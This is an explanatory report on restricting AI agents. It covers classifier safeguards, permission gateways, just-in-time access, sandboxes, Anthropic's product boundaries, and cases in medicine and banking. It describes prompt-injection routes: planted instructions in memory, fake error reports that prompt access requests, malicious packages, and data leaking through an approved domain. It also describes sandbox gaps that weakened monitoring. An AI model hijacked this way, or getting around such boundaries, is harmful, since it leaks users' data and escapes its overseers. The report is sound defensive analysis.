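Safeguards against misuse can now have very little effect on ordinary use, on average. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. These classifiers apply a written set of rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version, which refused 0.05% of real customer traffic, or one request in 2,000. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to computing costs. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got the protected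 model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The 0.05% includes any requests the system was right to refuse, so the share it wrongly refused may be even lower. But a low overall rate can still mean frequent refusals for a few customers. If one request in 1,000 were about virology and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would refuse half of them at the same overall rate. Cybersecurity defenders have faced high refusal rates, so classifiers for hacking are probably less precise.

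A filtered model may answer confidently but wrongly instead of openly refusing. Refusal training can reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford found that models could still learn to refuse medical questions after token filtering, and that they applied this training to new questions better than an unfiltered model did. Classifiers are also easier to correct than filtering. If a classifier blocks too many vaccine researchers, the developer can adjust it or exempt them, while restoring filtered knowledge requires further training.

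These advantages disappear when a developer releases a model openly, so filtering is more valuable there despite its limits. For a model that stays on the developer's own computers, filtering is a backup for when a classifier fails.

Many developers already filter their training data, but not always for dangerous skills. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before training, then training the model separately for safety. It lists filters for specific kinds of harm only as a plan for future models.

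## Do restrictions still work as agents take on more open-ended work?

Filtering changes what a model knows, but someone still has to decide what an agent may access. That is fairly easy when the job is to pay an invoice. It is much harder for open-ended work, where nobody can list the steps in advance and so nobody knows which permissions the agent will need. For example, a company might ask an agent to find out why its website has become slow and fix the problem. The cause could be a fault in the company's code, an overloaded database, a supplier's service, or a setting that an employee changed last week.

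### Why longer jobs strain the limits

The company could give the agent access to everything that might be at fault, but the agent would turn out not to need most of it. With access only to the code, the agent would fail whenever the database was at fault. Granting permissions for each task works well when the request shows which ones the task needs, but here the agent has to investigate to find out.

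More of the agent's actions also come to depend on what it reads. Suppose each step of a job has a 5% chance of being one where untrusted text, such as a customer's error report, determines what the agent should do next. A job of 5 steps then has a 23% chance of including at least one such step, and a job of 50 steps has a 92% chance. Under the simplest label policies, a single such step blocks every consequential action after it.

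Writing the policies takes work even for a small agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and names the appointment in an email explaining the change to a colleague. There was no attacker, and every tool worked as intended.

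To foresee such problems, Doshi and colleagues adapt a method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. Developers list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then work out how the agent could cause them to lose it. They then turn the most important dangers into rules that software can check before each tool call. One rule might keep an event's details out of emails to people who aren't attending, unless the user agrees. Another might require the agent to notify all attendees whenever it moves an event.

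Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of this design by having a program search through possible sequences of actions up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private information to leak. With them, it found none, and the agent could still move meetings and tell people about the change. But the method starts from a known purpose and set of tools. They chose a narrow agent because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent with a wide scope. They add that the labels such rules rely on are often laborious to write by hand and unreliable when software infers them.

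Policies can also go out of date. Anthropic warns that a tool running on somebody else's server can change its behaviour at any time after a user approves it. An agent that works for months is more likely than one that works briefly to be using such a tool when it changes.

### Do small risks add up?

An agent that runs for longer will also meet more attacks. If each attack has a probability p of success, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is:

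1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On prompt-injection benchmarks, a single attack succeeds against some recent models about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The attacks probably aren't independent, because the same model, safeguards and instructions face all of them. Suppose that one agent in ten has a weakness that lets 1% of attacks succeed, while the other nine resist every attack. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but the risk grows differently:

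| Attacks on each agent | Chance of at least one success, if all agents are equally vulnerable | Chance of at least one success, if only one agent in ten is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts, which is closer to the last column even though attackers could adapt their later attempts. This is weak evidence because the 0.1% figure is rounded. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would also succeed at least once about 5% of the time.

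Shared weaknesses make a given agent less likely to be hijacked at all, but they don't reduce the average number of successful attacks. In both columns of the table, 1,000 attacks on each agent produce an average of one success per agent. With shared weaknesses, those successes fall on the vulnerable agents, at about ten each. An attacker who finds a weakness in a popular product can also use it against everyone who has that product.

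One successful attack can also lead to others. Anthropic points out that agents keep more and more information between sessions, such as notes about the user and files for unfinished jobs. If a planted instruction gets into that information, the agent will read it again at the start of every session, so the instruction may cause harm long after the agent first read it.

The calculation counts attacks, not pages or messages. If one web page in 10,000 contained an attack, an agent reading 500 pages a day would take about 55 years to encounter 1,000 attacks. An assistant with a public email address could receive that many in an afternoon, because an attacker can keep writing to it. The calculation also treats all successful attacks alike, though a false sentence in a summary may do much less harm than a fraudulent bank transfer. Restricting the agent's authority can keep the damage from a successful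 attack small, even when it doesn't make one less likely.

### Can limits outside an agent leave it flexible inside?

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) argues that agents can do open-ended work under strict limits if the limits are outside the agent. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, points out that people use agents instead of ordinary programs because agents can cope with situations nobody planned for. That flexibility makes it hard to guarantee safety by controlling how an agent thinks. Brooker therefore recommends controlling what the agent can do, using a layer of ordinary software that the agent can't change or bypass.

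In this design, everything the agent does to the outside world passes through a single gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and checks each use against a policy, while network controls block every other route. For example, a shop's policy might limit its refund agent to one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The agent could question the customer, examine photographs of the damage and contact the delivery company, in whatever order made sense. If the shop had sold 200 items at £40 each, the agent could refund at most £8,000, whatever it read.

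The policy covers only the effect of the agent's steps, so nobody had to list them. This is a good answer to the objection that open-ended work is too unpredictable to restrict. But the policy doesn't ensure that the agent makes good decisions, so a persuasive customer could still get an undeserved refund.

Microsoft makes much the same argument. It recommends that an agent be fully capable inside its environment, while an enforcement layer beyond the agent's reach controls what it can do outside. Microsoft adds that people with different authority in a business may share one agent, so the enforcement layer has to check who is making a request as well as what the agent is trying to do.

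Someone still has to decide which effects to permit. A refund is naturally limited by the item's price, but a limit that software can check is harder to write for "fix the website". Brooker describes an Amazon product that converts policies written in everyday language into exact rules. This saves people from learning a specialised policy language, but the resulting rules can differ from what they meant. Exact rules also give little protection if a permitted tool has unexpected side effects, and Brooker says developers must build tools to prevent these.

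### Granting authority when the need arises

If nobody can tell at the start what an agent will need, the agent could ask when it finds out. This is often called just-in-time authority. Jain (2026), in *Unlock Agent Autonomy*, a talk by an executive at the software company Docker, gives the example of an agent that investigates a technical fault and requests access to a company's code and internal messages as it goes along. The company with the slow website could use the same approach:

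1. The agent starts with permission to read the website's performance records.
2. The records show that the slowdown began after a change to the code, so the agent asks to read the code. The system grants access for an hour.
3. The agent finds the fault and asks to edit a copy of the code. The system grants this and withdraws access to the performance records.
4. The agent submits its repair, and the system withdraws its remaining access.

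If an agent requests access to systems only as it needs them, it never gets access to the ones it turns out not to need. Suppose that five systems might be relevant to a six-hour job, but the agent uses only two, for three hours each. Permanent access to all five would give an attacker 30 system-hours during the job in which to exploit that access, while access on request that ends when the agent stops using each system would give 6.

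Deciding which requests to grant is difficult. If a person decides, a long job could bring back approval fatigue, although an agent would ask for access to a new system much less often than it runs a command. If software decides, somebody has to write its rules. Either way, an attacker may be able to trigger a request. For example, an attacker could file a false error report that places the fault in the customer database, and the agent's request to read the database would then look reasonable.

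Withdrawing access also doesn't make the agent forget what it has read. Starting a new session would, but the agent would then lose useful information along with anything private.

Parts of this approach are already in use. Claude Cowork gives each session its own access token, which carries less authority than the user has and can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's access. But the evidence that just-in-time authority works for long, unpredictable jobs is still mostly examples and demonstrations.

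### Working on copies and undoing mistakes

An agent needs less authority if it works on a copy. The website agent can edit a copy of the code, run it, break it and start again without affecting customers. Automatic tests and a colleague can then check the repair before it goes live. The company only has to decide whether to accept the finished repair, rather than approve hundreds of individual steps.

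This works best when checking the result is easier than producing it. A simple test can show whether the copy of the site is faster, but not whether the agent has added a hidden way for an attacker to get in. Reviewers also have more to check as agents become more capable. A person can read a 20-line repair carefully, but a 20,000-line rewrite might take weeks to review.

Some actions are safe enough to allow without a check beforehand because people can undo them. Claude Cowork can let its agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This protection is useful, but the agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it. People can recover the file only if the computer keeps earlier versions and somebody notices the mistake while those versions still exist.

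Nobody can take back a password once an attacker has seen it, and money sent to a fraudster is often hard to recover. Limits on sending data and making payments therefore have to work before the agent acts. Limits on editing can be looser if there are good backups. Anthropic similarly notes that a company can use a read-only database agent far more widely than one that changes live data.

### Why software engineering is the hard case

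Programmers want agents to read documentation, install other people's code, run programs and publish the results, all of which can be dangerous. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for the university's engineers, points out that the computer running such an agent usually also holds passwords and keys for systems that people depend on. An attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to reach those systems too.

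Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tried to apply their six designs to ten kinds of agent. Four of the designs suited an assistant that organises files, but only the dual-LLM design suited a coding agent. They compared it with two simpler forms of protection:

| Protection for a coding agent | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves sensitive actions, such as installing code | Obvious attacks, if the user notices them | Much of the time the agent was meant to save |
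| The agent can use only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions | As much as the sandbox and the choice of tools allow | Access to most of what other people have written |
| A quarantined model turns outside material into a strictly formatted list of functions | Almost all planted instructions, if the format is strict enough | Explanations and examples |

User approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks because a hijacked agent can cause harm without doing anything suspicious itself. It can write a program that depends on a malicious package and leave the user to install the package when the program won't run. It can also put a harmful web request in the finished code, where the user may not notice it.

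The strictly formatted list is the safest of these options. For example, it might limit each function name to 30 characters, which leaves little room for malicious instructions. But programmers often read documentation for its explanations and examples, which the list omits. The list could also be inaccurate, so a malicious page might still lead the agent to use a function wrongly.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think developers can secure narrow agents but not general-purpose ones. A coding agent falls between the two. Developers could protect it against most planted instructions, but only by withholding much of the material that makes it useful.

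Twin Agent's results on bug fixing are more encouraging. It matched an undefended agent, even though the model that read untrusted text passed only short hints to the model that changed the code.

Software engineering also has advantages that other open-ended work lacks. Code is easy to copy, programmers already keep every earlier version, and much of the testing is automatic. These advantages make a coding agent comparatively easy to confine, although it is still hard to protect from what it reads. The hardest part is checking the finished code, which will eventually run outside the sandbox with whatever authority its users give it.

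### Three products with different boundaries

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines Claude in three products. They can be compared because they run related models within quite different boundaries. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the products have different users and Anthropic didn't measure how much work each could complete.

| Product and boundary | What the agent can do | Blast radius | What Anthropic missed |
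|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Write and run code, and create files | The container, unless the isolation fails | None of the failures it describes |
| Claude Code, a sandbox on the user's machine | Read the user's files, run commands and change files in the project | Mainly the project folder | Some settings took effect before the user agreed to trust a project; users could pass on an attacker's instructions |
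| Claude Cowork, a sealed virtual machine on the user's computer | Work with files in a folder the user selects | That folder, and any services the user connects | Data could leave through an approved domain; security software couldn't see inside |

The temporary container is the safest for users, because the agent's code never runs on their computers and its files disappear after the session. This isolation also makes it the least suited to open-ended work, because the agent can't open the user's other files or return to its workspace the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that the design limits what Claude can achieve as well as the damage it can do.

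Claude Code has much more authority. Its sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added the sandbox. This suggests that a tighter boundary can give an agent more freedom to work without interruption, though it doesn't prove that the agent finished more jobs.

The failures in Claude Code occurred where the boundary didn't apply. When a user opened a project, Claude Code acted on some of the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run its own commands. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. After the exercise in which an employee ran an attacker's prompt, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

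Claude Cowork's fixed boundary is a virtual machine, which acts like a separate computer that can access only the folder the user has selected. The user's passwords stay outside it. At first, the whole agent ran inside this machine, but if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's decision-making outside, while the code that the agent executes stayed inside. Anthropic also moved some tools outside, partly because they had to work with other programs on the user's computer.

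Data could still leave through Anthropic's own domain, because allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function behind it. The repaired version checks that each request carries the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. This limits what the agent can do at the domain as well as whether it can connect.

The sealed machine also made the agent harder to supervise, because companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve records of what the agent did, but Anthropic admits that these don't replace live monitoring. Restricting an agent can therefore make it harder to monitor, which matters more for long jobs that people don't follow step by step.

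Across all three products, the standard isolation software held up, and the failures came from parts Anthropic had built itself. This is encouraging for simple boundaries, but open-ended work needs more exceptions to them, such as connections to new services, and each exception is likely to require new software that could fail.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators have faced a similar problem in deciding how much authority to give medical AI. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. The AI chooses from a short list of treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients apply these treatments to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle any other medication.

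The authority is also limited in time and purpose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's approved proposal. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company also can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm that the AI's prescriptions cause.

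Physicians review the AI's work less closely as the pilot progresses. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
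| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and gets the state's written approval. Seeing no serious events among the first 100 patients wouldn't prove much, because there would be about a 5% chance of that even if 3% of patients would suffer one. Physicians will also have stopped some bad prescriptions during that stage. The short list of fairly safe treatments probably limits harm more than these targets do.

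An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it can be to decide when an AI is ready. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. Physicians were still involved after five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a second physician considered the disputed cases, the share that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97%.

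An AI with those results would fail a 95% target if the regulator counted only the first physician's opinion, but pass if it accepted either physician's. Doctronic's figures therefore show that a target for loosening restrictions needs a precise definition, though they can't be used to predict how Nolla's AI will do because the two pilots involve different tasks.

Utah has expanded AI's role by granting separate permissions instead of a general licence to practise medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October, including one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. This approach suits work that divides into recognisable services. It would be less helpful for a patient with several unexplained symptoms, since nobody would know in advance which service the patient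 needed.

### JPMorgan's refusal of outside agents

Some organisations refuse to give agents any authority. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks.

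JPMorgan objects partly to how agents get access. The bank told Hong that it blocks agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports secure, customer-authorised data sharing. An agent with a customer's password may be able to do almost anything the customer can, even if its task is only to check a balance. Data sharing can give it the balance without letting it move money. So customers can still get financial advice from an agent, but they can't ask an outside agent to log in and pay a bill.

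A bank could also offer something in between. Hong describes how the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers use AI assistants to analyse investments, set up savings plans and place trades. Customers must approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A hijacked assistant could still recommend a bad investment, but it couldn't send the customer's savings to a stranger.

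JPMorgan doesn't object to long-running agents in general. In June, InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reported that the bank planned to introduce its own later in the year. JPMorgan can choose the tools and limits of its own agents but may know nothing about those of a customer's agent. It may also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents away from its customers, so its refusal is not clear evidence of how dangerous those agents are.

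Banks might not need to refuse agents entirely if they could identify them better. Meta, whose Muse agent can connect to financial accounts, is working on a standard way for an agent to identify itself and obtain a customer's permission. A bank could then give the agent its own limited access instead of treating it as the customer. But verifying an agent's identity wouldn't show whether someone had hijacked it.

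### Which open-ended work can people still restrict?

The steps of a job can be unpredictable even when its permitted effects are easy to state. Restrictions fit that kind of work well, provided that the permitted effects are enough to finish the job and people can tolerate the worst of them. This varies a lot between jobs:

| Open-ended work | Limits someone could set in advance | Harm that would remain |
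|---|---|---|
| Research a public question | Read public pages and report only to the user | A false or slanted report |
| Repair a program | Edit a copy and submit the changes for review | A hidden flaw that reviewers miss |
| Handle refunds | One refund per order, up to the price paid | Refunds to people who don't deserve them |
| Fix a live website | Restart servers and restore earlier versions | A longer breakdown if the repair needs more authority |
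| Manage someone's messages and money | Write to known contacts and make small payments | Leaks, misleading messages and wrong payments |

Research is easy to restrict if the agent has no private information. If it does have some, even its web searches could reveal part of it. An agent researching a company's secret merger might therefore have to work from a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web, which could make it miss something important.

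Restrictions work well for repairing a program because the agent can do nearly all the work on a copy. The same is true of analysing data, designing a building or drafting a contract. In each case, people can give the agent great freedom while it works and still decide what to do with the result. This protection weakens as the results become too long or difficult for anyone to check.

Restrictions are harder to apply when an agent repairs a live website, because it has to change something customers are using and waiting for approval prolongs the breakdown. The company can approve reversible actions in advance, such as restoring yesterday's version. If the repair requires a permanent change to the database, the agent can prepare it on a copy and wait for an engineer to approve it. This would work for many faults, but an unusual one overnight might stay unfixed until an engineer was available.

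An agent that manages a person's messages and money is harder still to restrict. It reads what strangers write, has access to private information, and takes actions that nobody can reliably undo. Almost any recipient or amount could be right in some situation, so a precise limit will sometimes block what the user wants. The user can allow small payments to known suppliers and messages to existing contacts, and approve anything else personally. If most of the work involves new people and unusual payments, the user will have to spend a lot of time on approvals or accept the risk of much greater harm.
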